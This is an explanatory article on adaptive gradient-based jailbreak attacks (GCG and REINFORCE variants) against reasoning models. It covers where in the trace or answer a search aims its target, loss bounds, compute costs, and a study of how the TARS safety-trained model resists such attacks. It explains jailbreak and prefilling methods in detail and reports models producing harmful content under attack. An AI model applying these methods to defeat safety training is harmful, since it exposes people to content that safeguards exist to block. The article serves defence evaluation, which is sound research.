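# Adaptive gradient-based jailbreak attacks on reasoning models: which part of the output they target, what they cost, and what they show about defences

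## Reasoning models and the search for adversarial suffixes

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse. People write many jailbreaks by hand, as stories or role-plays. Programs find others by adding a short string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a request and changing that string until the model complies. Researchers call the string an adversarial suffix. The standard method for finding one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would alter the output.

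GCG dates from 2023, when chat models answered immediately. The strongest models now usually write out long reasoning before they answer, and the user often doesn't see it. An attacker, or a tester trying to find the weakness first, can therefore now aim the search at the start of the reasoning, its end, all of it, or the answer that follows.

### A trace, then an answer

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a reasoning trace before its final answer. It generates one token at a time, like any other language model, and each new token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far. The trace is the text between a start-of-thinking marker and an end-of-thinking marker. The final answer is the text after the end marker. With x for the prompt, z for the trace and y for the answer, the probability of a whole output splits into two factors:

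p(z, y | x) = p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

A change to the prompt can therefore alter the answer in two ways, directly and by way of the trace.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one way to train such a model. The researchers rewarded a base model equally for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the markers, but set no reward on what the reasoning contained. Over training, the traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the model began to go back over its earlier steps. For the released model, R1, they added a safety reward that covered the entire response, including the trace. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to reason about whether a request is harmful, but computed their safety reward from the answer alone. Whether training ever penalised a harmful trace therefore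 varies from model to model.

The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) explains in *What Is Reasoning* that the markers are special tokens, but the text between them is ordinary generated text, and that software reads the markers and routes the trace away from the user. Some programs also write the markers themselves, inserting the start marker to make the model reason, or the end marker straight away to stop it from reasoning.

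Companies differ on who may read the reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw trace of a Claude model. The developer gets either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on recent models. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, with hidden reasoning tokens and an optional summary. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes an output that includes the trace in a separate field beside the answer. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can read the full trace, and OpenAI publishes a guide for those who run its open models, *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

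### What the attacker has and knows

White-box access means the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. Black-box access means the attacker sees only outputs, as a paying customer does. How much of a reasoning model's output a black-box attacker sees depends on the provider, since DeepSeek's customers can read the reasoning trace and Anthropic's cannot.

GCG needs white-box access, but a suffix found on an open model can also work against a closed one. Researchers call this a transfer attack. The suffixes usually read as gibberish, and Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* that existing defences easily detect them. Their method looks for fluent text instead and needs no direct access to gradients, which puts it somewhere between white-box and black-box.

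An attacker with white-box access can also use soft tokens instead of real ones. A model first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers. A soft token is an arbitrary vector of this kind that need not match anything in the vocabulary, so nobody can type one into a chat window. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), a thesis at ETH Zürich, Akar used soft tokens as an upper bound on what a suffix of real tokens might achieve, because the optimiser isn't restricted to the vocabulary.

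An adaptive attack is one that the attacker redesigns or re-optimises using knowledge of the particular defence. Full white-box access does not by itself make an attack adaptive. A tester who has that access but runs GCG on a reasoning model exactly as it was first run on a chat model has not adapted the attack. A defence that has survived only unadapted attacks has not been tested thoroughly.

### How GCG finds a suffix

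Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, searched for suffixes that make the model begin its response by agreeing to help and repeating the request. They did not target a complete harmful answer because any request has many possible answers, and a text that fits one request is useless for finding a suffix that works on many. They included the request in the target because a search for agreement alone might find a suffix that changes the subject, so that the model agrees to tell a joke instead.

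The output text whose probability the search tries to raise is the target string. For a target of H tokens, t₁ to t_H, and an input x that includes the suffix, the loss is

L(x) = −log p(t₁ … t_H | x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

The loss falls as the target becomes more likely. Calculating it takes little compute because the target comes directly after the input. The program can therefore feed the model both together and read off all the probabilities in one pass, without having the model generate anything.

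The suffix consists of discrete tokens, so the program cannot lower this loss through small adjustments, as it could with continuous numbers. Nor can it try every swap, because the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens. Instead, it uses the gradient to estimate which swaps would lower the loss most. For each position in the suffix, it computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each possible token. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this derivative as the dot product of the candidate token's embedding with the gradient of the loss at the current embedding. Ranking tokens this way assumes that the loss changes linearly from its present value. The program shortlists the k best tokens for each position and randomly draws a number of single-token swaps from the shortlists. It then runs the model on each altered suffix to get its true loss, adopts the best one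 and starts again with fresh gradients.

Here is one step of an invented, harmless case. The request is "Name a drink", and the target string is "Tea". The suffix has two tokens, chosen from four words: hot, cold, leaf and stone. With the current suffix, "stone cold", the model gives "Tea" a probability of 0.05, so the loss is −ln 0.05, or 3.00. One backward pass yields a number for every word at both positions.

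| Position in the suffix | hot | cold | leaf | stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (now "stone") | −1.4 | −0.2 | −1.9 | +0.3 |
| Second (now "cold") | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.6 | +0.8 |

The estimated effect of a swap is the new word's number minus the current word's. Replacing "stone" with "leaf" gives −1.9 − 0.3 = −2.2, which predicts a loss of 0.80. With a shortlist of two words per position, the program keeps "leaf" and "hot" for both positions. That gives four possible swaps, and the program draws three of them to test.

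| Candidate suffix | Loss predicted from the gradient | Measured probability of "Tea" | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaf cold | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| hot cold | 1.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| stone leaf | 2.30 | 0.08 | 2.53 |

The program adopts "hot cold", although the gradient predicted that "leaf cold" would do better. The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a whole word is a larger change, so its predictions are good enough for drawing up a shortlist but not for choosing from it. The program did not test the fourth swap, "stone hot", which might have been better still. The next round starts from "hot cold" and computes all eight numbers again, because how well a word works in one position depends on the word next to it.

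Zou and colleagues used 20-token suffixes and shortlists of 256. They ran 512 trials per step for 500 steps, or about a quarter of a million trial evaluations for one suffix. Although the search is called greedy, the algorithm as they wrote it adopts the best candidate in each batch even when that candidate is worse than the suffix it replaces.

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" searched for a suffix that works on many requests by summing the gradients and losses over 25 of them, adding each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. One such suffix succeeded on 98% of 100 unseen requests to Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and another on 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had more safety training. Suffixes from open models transferred less consistently, succeeding on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2,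 where a request counted as a success if any of several suffixes worked. All of these models are long out of date, and none wrote a hidden reasoning trace.

### Why the opening phrase carried the rest

It is a little surprising that this worked, because the search raised the probability of just a dozen harmless words, and the model then wrote pages of forbidden text. Zou and colleagues' intuition was that once a compliant opening is the most likely one, the model is in a kind of mode and continues in it.

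In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained models with their base models. Using 330 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers, they measured how far the two models' predictions diverged at each token. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and small afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted its continuation almost as the base model did. They called this shallow safety alignment.

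Qi and colleagues' other experiments are consistent with this. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock refusals in 96.1% of cases. When they forced the Llama-2 base model, which had no safety training, to begin with a stock apology and refusal, its rate of harmful output fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they forced safety-trained models to begin with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate rose from near zero to over 50%. They attribute this to how the models are trained. People who write example answers for training don't write replies that start out harmful and then turn into refusals, and a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful openings that a low reward would discourage.

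This explains suffix attacks well, but not completely. Xu and colleagues point out that a model under GCG attack can produce the target opening phrase and then refuse anyway. The phrase was always a proxy for what the attacker wanted, and in older models it was at most a good one.

Defenders also relied on the fact that safety depends on the opening tokens. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) lists defences that guard only the first two or the first five tokens during generation. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. Its method trains a model to write an assessment of the request before a decision, and the effect of the training then spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision. This shows that the tokens on which safety depends can move away from the opening, but it doesn't prove that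 ordinary reasoning traces behave the same way, because the format was built for this purpose.

### What reasoning first does to the search

A reasoning model's output begins with its reasoning trace. If an attacker runs GCG unchanged, the compliant phrase it targets has to appear at the start of the trace, before the model has written any of its answer. According to OpenAI, its models' traces run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. The model can use those tokens to reconsider the request, and reconsidering is part of what the training rewards, at least on mathematics and code.

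Suppose the attacker aims at the opening of the final answer instead. Now the loss is hard to compute. The text before the target includes a trace that does not exist until the model writes it, and that may come out differently for every suffix the program tries. To get the true probability of an answer, one would have to add up over all possible traces:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The attack can no longer rely on a single pass that takes little compute. Kim and colleagues judged this route infeasible because a trace can run past 1,000 tokens and would widen the search. They instead placed their target string directly after the start marker, so that a harmful reply would replace the reasoning. Their judgement depended on their resources and doesn't prove that the route is infeasible, but it does show the practical difficulty for an attacker.

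Suffix attacks on older models could assume that the output and the answer start in the same place. That assumption fails for reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace first, but this doesn't make them safe from suffixes. The answer may depend on the trace as strongly as an older model's reply depended on its opening phrase, in which case an attacker who controls the trace also controls the answer.

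### Where the suffix sits and where the target sits

Discussions of these attacks often conflate where the adversarial tokens appear in the input with where the target string appears in the output. "Attacking the reasoning" usually means that the target string is in the reasoning trace, while the adversarial suffix is still in the user's message.

| Part of the sequence | Who writes it | Its part in a suffix attack |
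|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developer | Fixed |
| Request | Attacker, as the user | Fixed |
| Adversarial suffix | Attacker's search program | The only tokens that the search changes |
| Start-of-thinking marker | Model or surrounding software | Fixed |
| Reasoning trace | Model | Possible target position, at its start, at its end or throughout |
| End-of-thinking marker | Model | Possible target, to end the reasoning early |
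| Final answer | Model | Possible target position |

The target position is where in the output the attacker wants the target string to appear. An attacker can vary it without moving the suffix, as Kim and colleagues did. Zou and colleagues did the reverse in one experiment, keeping the target at the very start of the output while the adversarial tokens made up the entire user message, with no request before them.

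In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first tokens of the model's output directly, as Qi and colleagues did. This requires control over how the model generates text, which anyone who runs an open model has. An adversarial suffix only makes the model more likely to generate a particular opening itself.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The defence success rate is the share that do not, so the two add up to 100% when they are measured on the same attempts with the same judge. Most of the difficulty is in defining what counts as an attempt and what counts as achieving the goal.

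Zou and colleagues ran two tests. In one, the model had to output an exact harmful string. In the other, it had to make a reasonable attempt at a harmful task, which sometimes required a human to judge. Many later experimenters simply counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, compared this phrase-matching with GPT-4o's judgement of the content. The success rate for a small Qwen model was 93.3% by phrase-matching but 62.6% by GPT-4o's judgement, and for a small Llama model it fell from 68.7% to 39.9%. Phrase-matching failed altogether on gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, because its traces rarely contained the phrases. GPT-4o judged 4.0% of that model's outputs harmful. Tan and colleagues attributed the low figure to the model's size, but unlike the other two, it also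 reasons before answering, and either difference could explain the result.

Success rates also depend on how attempts are counted. When Zou and colleagues tried several suffixes on each request and counted any success, their rate on GPT-4 was 46.9%, compared with 34.5% for the best single suffix. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can retry freely.

Evaluating attacks on reasoning models also requires deciding which text to judge. Kim and colleagues scored only the text after the marker that ends the reasoning trace, or the whole output if the marker never appeared. Under that rule, a harmful passage in the trace followed by a refusal in the answer counts as a successful defence, and they saw such outputs. The rule makes sense for a service that hides the trace, but much less for one that sends the trace to the user or for an open model on the attacker's own machine.

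## What theory says about aiming at the final answer

An attacker who wants a harmful final answer would ideally search for the suffix that makes such an answer most probable, whatever reasoning the model writes first. This objective is easy to write down but takes a great deal of computation to evaluate, so published attacks optimise a substitute that takes less. How well they work depends partly on how closely the substitute matches the original objective.

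### The sum over traces

With the suffix s written separately from the request x, the sum over traces z that gives the probability of the attacker's answer y becomes

p(y | x, s) = Σ_z p(z | x, s) · p(y | x, s, z)

and the ideal search would minimise the answer loss, −log p(y | x, s). Each term of the sum belongs to one trace, and multiplies the chance that the model writes the trace by the chance that the answer then follows. The suffix appears in both factors.

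The sum has a term for every possible reasoning trace, which is far too many to add up. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 1,000-token traces has about 4,700 digits. Researchers who train reasoning models face the same sum, because they want to make correct answers more probable without dictating the reasoning. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) says that computing the sum and its gradients exactly is impractical, and *In-Token Rationality Optimization* (2025) calls direct optimisation intractable. The same mathematics applies to attacks, except that the attacker changes the suffix instead of the model's weights.

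In this invented example, the request is "Name a drink", the attacker wants the answer "Tea", and the model can write only three traces, so the sum is small enough to do by hand.

| Trace | Probability of the trace | Probability of "Tea" after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers hot drinks | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.120 |
| Considers cold drinks | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| Considers asking a question back | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

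The products add up to 0.135, so the answer loss is −ln 0.135, or 2.00. Almost nine-tenths of that probability comes from a trace that the model writes only one time in five. A program that sampled a single trace would probably get the one about cold drinks, and would estimate the probability of "Tea" as close to zero.

### What attackers aim at instead

| Objective | Text whose probability the search raises | Text the model must generate for the search | Relation to the answer loss |
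|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the trace | A short target string right after the start-of-thinking marker | None | No guaranteed relation |
| Empty trace | The end-of-thinking marker at once, then the answer | None | Upper bound |
| One fixed trace | A trace sampled earlier, then the answer | One trace, before the search | Upper bound |
| Expected harm | Whichever sampled outputs a judge scores as harmful | New outputs at every step | Counts every harmful answer, not just one |

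The start-of-trace objective applies GCG's original objective to a reasoning model. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) still states that original objective. If the search succeeds completely, every trace opens with the target string. The probability of the harmful answer is then its average over those traces, and the objective does not control that average.

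In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) call an objective inconsistent if improving it does not necessarily make the attack more successful. They show a suffix that gave Gemma 1.1 7B, a chat model that does not reason, a more than 60% chance of opening with the target phrase, but the model then completed the response harmlessly.

The empty-trace objective, associated with *To Think or Not to Think* (2025) and its study of the "unthinking vulnerability", targets the end-of-thinking marker followed directly by the start of the answer. The empty trace is one term in the sum over traces, and it takes very little compute to score, but the term starts out tiny in a model that nearly always reasons. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the probability of an answer without thinking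 from its probability averaged over traces. An attacker who raises the first gains nothing unless the model actually skips its reasoning or the software around it writes the end marker.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) used a fixed-trace objective against OpenAI's o1 models. They sampled traces from the model, then optimised soft tokens to raise the log probability of a sampled trace followed by the attacker's answer. This objective accounts for the model's reasoning only through the sampled traces.

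### One trace gives an upper bound

No term in the sum can be negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as any single term. For any trace z₀,

p(y | x, s) ≥ p(z₀ | x, s) · p(y | x, s, z₀)

Taking negative logarithms reverses the inequality:

−log p(y | x, s) ≤ −log p(z₀ | x, s) − log p(y | x, s, z₀)

The right-hand side is the fixed-trace loss. In the drinks example, it is 2.12 for the trace about hot drinks and 4.27 for the trace about cold drinks, both above the true answer loss of 2.00. It is enough for the attacker to make the fixed-trace loss low, because the answer loss is never higher.

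It isn't necessary, though. Suppose a swap in the suffix steers the model towards iced tea, so that "Tea" now follows the cold-drinks trace half the time. The same swap raises the probability of that trace to 0.80 and cuts that of the hot-drinks trace to 0.10. The probability of "Tea" rises to 0.461 and the answer loss falls to 0.77, a large gain for the attacker. But if the fixed trace is the hot-drinks one, the fixed-trace loss rises from 2.12 to 2.81, and the search scores the swap as worse than no change.

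The guarantee also applies only to the level of the loss, not to each step of the search. The answer loss can rise even as the bound falls slightly, if the other traces lose more than the fixed one gains.

When the trace is long, the bound is so loose that it guarantees practically nothing about the answer. If the model gives each token of a 1,000-token trace a probability of 0.8, the trace alone adds 223 to the loss. A 20-token answer adds only 46, even if the model gives each of its tokens a probability of just 0.1. The trace also dominates the search, because a token swap that makes the fixed trace slightly more likely can rank above one that makes the answer more likely. If fixed-trace attacks work on long traces, it is probably because a suffix that produces the answer after one trace also tends to produce it after similar ones, not because of the bound.

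If an attacker drops the trace term and scores only the answer given the fixed trace, the result is no longer an upper bound on the true loss. For the hot-drinks trace, it is 0.51, far below the true loss of 2.00. The search could also push it to zero with a suffix under which the model never writes that trace.

Zhou and colleagues derive a bound from K sampled traces and show that it never loosens as K grows. They draw the traces from a second model that is given a correct answer as a hint, so the reasoning is more likely to lead to that answer. By the same logic, a trace that the model generated while reaching an honest answer gives a loose bound for a dishonest one.

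### Traces change with the suffix

The program samples each stored trace from the model under one particular suffix. After a swap, the model may reason differently, so the old trace may no longer represent what it would write. In the drinks example, about two of ten traces stored before the swap would mention hot drinks, when the right number is now one. That error is small because the traces are few and the swap changes their probabilities only a little. Real traces are long, and small changes in the probability of each token multiply, so the error can be much larger.

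A program can in principle correct for this by weighting each old trace by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. But if a swap makes every token of a 1,000-token trace 1% more likely, the whole trace becomes about 21,000 times as likely, and a 1% decrease per token makes it about 23,000 times less likely. One or two traces can therefore dominate the average. Zhou and colleagues found in training that ratios over thousands of tokens vary too much to use directly, so they used the geometric mean of the per-token ratios, which is steadier but biased.

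Sampling also blocks the ordinary gradient. A model generates text by picking one token at a time from a list of probabilities. A tiny change in the suffix shifts those probabilities smoothly, but the picked token either stays the same or changes to a different one. The derivative of the sampled text is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined where the token changes, so the gradient of the answer loss cannot be backpropagated through the choice of trace.

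If the program feeds a stored trace back into the model, it can compute a gradient again. That gradient shows how the suffix affects the answer that follows this trace and, if the loss includes the trace term, how to make this trace more likely. It does not show whether a different line of reasoning would have worked better for the attacker.

One remedy is to differentiate the samples' probabilities instead of the samples themselves. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) does this in training. It samples traces from the current model, scores each on how well it predicts the known answer, and uses the average score as the objective. Geisler and colleagues applied the same kind of mathematics to suffix attacks.

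### Expected harm over sampled outputs

A model has a distribution of possible responses to any input. Geisler and colleagues look for the input that maximises the average harmfulness score of those responses, as rated by a second language model, the judge. If the judge's score is an accurate probability that a response is harmful, this average equals the probability of a harmful response.

For a reasoning model, with R(y) as the judge's score for a final answer, the objective would be

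E[R] = Σ_z Σ_y p(z | x, s) · p(y | x, s, z) · R(y)

This sums over answers as well as traces. The sum over answers matters because an attacker rarely needs one exact text. Even a perfect calculation of p(y | x, s) for a single harmful answer would leave out the other ways of writing it.

The gradient comes from REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm for reinforcement learning:

∇E[R] = E[ R(y) · ∇ log p(z, y | x, s) ]

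The program samples some outputs, has the judge score them, and averages the gradients of the outputs' log probabilities, weighted by their scores. It doesn't need gradients through the sampling or the judge. To reduce noise, Geisler and colleagues subtract from each score the average score of the other samples. The search then moves towards outputs that are more harmful than the rest and away from those that are less harmful.

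Their attack keeps GCG's single-token swaps and changes what the program scores. At each step it uses up to four outputs:

- a seed text, usually the standard affirmative phrase, which the model may extend
- the output the model gives when it always picks the most likely token
- one random sample
- a harmful output from earlier in the search, once there is one

The program then reuses these outputs and the judge's scores for all 512 candidate suffixes, and recalculates only how probable each candidate makes the outputs. It leaves the random sample out of this comparison because that sample would add noise. The outputs are slightly out of date for every candidate, but each candidate differs from the current suffix by only one token, and the program generates new outputs at the next step.

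The change raised GCG's success rate against chat models. On 200 harmful requests, the rate rose from 35% to 73% against Llama 3 8B and from 32% to 56% against Llama 2 7B. It rose from 2% to 23% against a version of Llama 3 8B trained with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the internal representations behind harmful text. A step of the modified attack took 2.6 to 13.2 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for standard GCG.

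On Llama 3 8B, adding a random output to the standard target left the success rate at 36%, so sampling by itself did not produce the gain. Adding the harmful output from earlier in the search, along with an extended seed, raised the rate to 56%, and adding the most likely output raised it to 73%. The judge's scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so a set of harmless samples gives the program outputs to move away from but very little information about which outputs to move towards.

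The gradient mattered less than one might expect. When Geisler and colleagues chose candidate swaps at random and used the new objective only to select the best one, they still beat standard GCG by a wide margin. Candidates from the old affirmative gradient also worked well when the new objective was used to select among them. This weakens the argument that sampling protects a reasoning model by blocking gradients. GCG needs the gradient only to shortlist candidates, so a rough gradient may be enough if the program scores them well.

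None of these experiments used a reasoning model, and the settings would need to change for one. Geisler and colleagues cut outputs off at 128 tokens during the search. Many reasoning models would still be in the middle of the trace at that point, so the judge would have no answer to score. The judge also rated partial responses of 20, 40 and 80 tokens to guide the search earlier. In a reasoning model, those scores would apply to the opening of the trace, so the search would again target the start of the output, which the objective was meant to avoid.

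Their method does not fully achieve consistency either. They acknowledge that with a small, deliberately biased set of samples, the practical loss only approximates the ideal one. Longer outputs would probably make the approximation worse because they can vary in more ways.

### What the search would cost

A rough calculation shows how much computation a trace adds to an attack. It uses a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size that Kim and colleagues trained, and the usual GCG budget of 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 evaluations. It assumes two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. It leaves out the single gradient pass in each step and the extra computation that attention requires over long texts.

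If each evaluation covers 80 tokens of request, suffix and target, the search needs

2 × 1.5 billion × 80 × 256,000 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁶ operations

Putting a fixed 1,000-token trace before the answer raises the length to 1,080 tokens and the total to about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, 13.5 times as many. The program cannot reuse its calculations for the trace, even though the text stays the same, because the trace comes after the suffix and every swap changes the model's internal calculations for all 1,000 tokens.

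| Search | Tokens the model generates | Operations | Time on one processor at 10¹⁴ operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short target, no trace | None | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 10 minutes |
| One fixed 1,000-token trace | 1,000 | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 2.3 hours |
| A new trace at every step | 500,000 | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 2.3 hours, plus generation |
| A new trace for every candidate | 256 million | 8 × 10¹⁷ | Depends on generation speed |

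The last three searches need almost the same number of operations but would take different amounts of time, because a model can read a finished trace in one pass but has to generate a new one token by token. Generating 256 million tokens one trace at a time, at 100 tokens a second, would take about 30 days. The 512 candidates in a step don't depend on each other, so a program can generate their traces in parallel. At a combined 10,000 tokens a second, the same 256 million tokens would take about seven hours.

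Generating a new trace at every step takes much less compute. Geisler and colleagues used the same schedule for ordinary responses, but with a handful of outputs per step instead of one trace. Generating 500,000 tokens at 100 a second takes under an hour and a half. Scoring four traces per step instead of one would roughly quadruple the number of operations, which is still manageable for a model this small.

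*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also found that sampling takes much less compute than searching. One optimisation step could take up to a hundred times as much compute as sampling a 256-token output. This roughly matches the figures here, where a step of the short-target search processes about 41,000 tokens, or 160 times the length of such an output. Most of the compute goes into testing hundreds of swaps, and a long trace adds to it mainly by making each test longer.

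### Is aiming at the answer infeasible?

Kim and colleagues objected that targeting the answer takes more compute and enlarges the search space. The number of possible suffixes doesn't change, though, because the program still chooses the same number of tokens from the same vocabulary. Instead, the program has to account for a wider range of outputs when it scores each suffix, so the scores are noisier and take more compute.

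The paper's model usually wrote reasoning traces much shorter than the 1,000 tokens the paper cited. When given a set of harmful requests without an attack, it wrote traces that averaged between 290 and 457 tokens, depending on the topic. Adding a fixed trace of that length would multiply the compute needed for the search by between 4.6 and 6.7, compared with 13.5 for a 1,000-token trace.

Their decision to rule it out is still understandable. A fixed-trace search with 1,000-token traces would take about 2.3 processor-hours per request, or about 920 for a single model across the 400 requests in their benchmark, compared with 68 for the short target. Training one of their models took 20 to 40 processor-hours (five to ten hours on four graphics processors), and they had many models to compare. But an attacker who cares about one request has to run only one search.

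Elsewhere in the same paper they predict, more modestly, that GCG aimed at the answer would be much less effective "with the same amount of compute" as long as the reasoning is intact. This is more plausible, because if each step takes 13.5 times as much compute, the compute for 500 ordinary steps is enough for only 37. They did not test this prediction.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that evaluations of defences should assume an attacker with a great deal of compute. They accept that a system can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than any existing technology can deliver, as in cryptography. But they don't count a defence as secure in that sense if a cluster of graphics processors could overcome it in 24 hours.

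By that standard, the length of the trace offers little protection to a small model. The computation required grows in proportion to model size. With 70 billion parameters and a fixed 10,000-token trace, the same calculation gives about 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1,000 processor-hours, for each request. That would deter a hobbyist and most university groups, but a company or a government could finish in a day with 42 processors.

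An attacker who has the resources to run the search may still find nothing. The fixed-trace bound is loose, stored traces become outdated, and harmless samples give the search little direction. More compute reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable, and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. A failed search aimed at the answer would therefore be weak evidence that a model is safe, since the search may have failed because of its objective rather than the model's defences.

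Kim and colleagues tested their model against GCG attacks aimed at the start of the trace, so their robustness figures don't show how it would do against a search aimed at its answers. They acknowledge that more compute or a better target string could produce a stronger attack, but expect it to hurt the models they compared theirs with as well. If they are right, their ranking of training methods could stay the same under such an attack even if the success rates changed.

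## Experiments that target the start of the reasoning

The simplest way to run GCG on a reasoning model is to target the start of its reasoning trace, which is the first thing the model writes. Kim and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) did this to a small model that they had trained to think about whether a request is harmful, using a method they call TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety). The model resisted about 90% of the attacks, but that figure depends heavily on where they put the target string and which part of the output they graded.

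### Training a small model to reason about safety

Kim and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model that doesn't reason before it answers. They had DeepSeek-R1 write four reasoning traces with answers for each of 1,000 harmful requests, and trained the small model to imitate about 3,600 of them. They kept this training light because heavier training left the model with less varied reasoning for the next stage to improve. The examples didn't have to be perfectly safe, as long as they showed what reasoning about a request looks like.

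The second stage was reinforcement learning on 2,000 requests. The model wrote eight responses to each request, and training made the higher-scoring responses more likely. If a request was harmful, an automatic moderation system rated the answer in several categories, such as hate and violence. With h for the highest of those ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward was

r = 1 if h < 0.1, and r = 1 − h otherwise

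For harmless requests, a second model rated how well the answer did what the user asked. A response without both thinking markers in the right order scored zero, whether or not the request was harmless.

When Kim and colleagues trained on harmful requests alone, the model reasoned less and began to refuse harmless questions, such as how to shoot a goal in football. They therefore mixed in ordinary requests and requests that sound harmful but aren't. With a larger share of harmful requests, the model became safer but refused more and reasoned less. The detailed GCG results come from a model trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

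They trained three kinds of comparison model on the same requests, with about the same amount of computation:

- a supervised model, which imitates eight traces and answers from DeepSeek-R1 for each request
- a preference-trained model, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses
- a model without reasoning, which goes through similar reinforcement learning but answers immediately

They also tested open-weight Llama models and two models with circuit breakers. Averaged over GCG and three other attacks, TARS had a better combination of safety and willingness to answer than any of these, including models with 8 billion parameters. For GCG alone, they give exact figures only for TARS and the supervised model.

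### Where they put the target

Kim and colleagues judged that targeting the final answer would take too much compute, so they placed the usual compliant phrase directly after the start-of-thinking marker. They describe this as adapting the attack to a reasoning model.

The attack hardly adapted GCG to reasoning models. GCG normally places its target phrase at the start of the model's output. Kim and colleagues had changed the prompt template so that it always includes the marker that opens the reasoning, which means the model's output starts with the reasoning itself. Someone who ran GCG on this template without knowing that the model reasons would have targeted the same position with the same phrase.

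When a model writes its own start marker, the attacker can use a target that comes right after the prompt, but the model then has to leave the marker out. The attacker can instead begin the target with the marker, in which case the model has to open a reasoning trace and then comply inside it.

The start of the trace may also be a poor place to attack TARS in particular. The reward depended only on the answer, so training penalised a harmful answer whatever trace came before it, and never penalised the trace itself. A model trained this way could well learn to write a safe answer after a harmful trace.

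### Three unusual outputs

Under attack, the TARS model sometimes produced outputs that don't look like reasoning followed by an answer. Kim and colleagues describe three patterns, with an example of each, but don't count how often each occurred.

Sometimes the model wrote an answer in the trace instead of reasoning, then wrote a second answer after the trace ended. When asked how to disable the tracker on a rental scooter, it filled the trace with a numbered list of instructions, then refused in the second answer. The instructions were mostly guesses about an app's settings menu, so even a user who could read the trace would have gained little from it.

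Other outputs complied only at the start. One request was for tips on swatting, which means making a hoax emergency call to send armed police to someone's home. The output opened with the compliant phrase, but its first sentence also included a warning that swatting is illegal, and the model then refused and never wrote the end marker.

In the remaining pattern, the model never closes its reasoning trace. In the example, the prompt asked for a death threat against a journalist. The model began with ordinary reasoning, called the request dangerous, refused and offered to help with something else. Kim and colleagues describe this as reasoning that never finishes, but the text does end. It lacks only the closing marker, so the refusal remains inside the trace.

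In the scooter and swatting examples, GCG made the model start its trace with the target compliant phrase, but the attack still failed. Geisler and colleagues had found the same weakness in attacks on chat models.

### How often the attack succeeded

Kim and colleagues used HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests with its own classifier for judging responses. They split the results by whether the end marker appeared.

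| Result under GCG | TARS | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with an end marker | 68.65% | 91.85% |
| Defence success, marker present | 92.79% | 82.73% |
| Defence success, marker missing | 83.82% | 78.90% |

To get an overall defence success rate, one weights each of the last two rows by the share of outputs it covers:

TARS: 0.6865 × 92.79 + 0.3135 × 83.82 = 63.70 + 26.28 ≈ 90.0%

Supervised: 0.9185 × 82.73 + 0.0815 × 78.90 = 75.99 + 6.43 ≈ 82.4%

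On 400 requests, those rates correspond to about 40 successful attacks on TARS and 70 on the supervised model. If each rate comes from 400 outputs, the gap is about three standard errors, so random variation in the outputs probably doesn't explain it. Retraining either model could still give a different gap.

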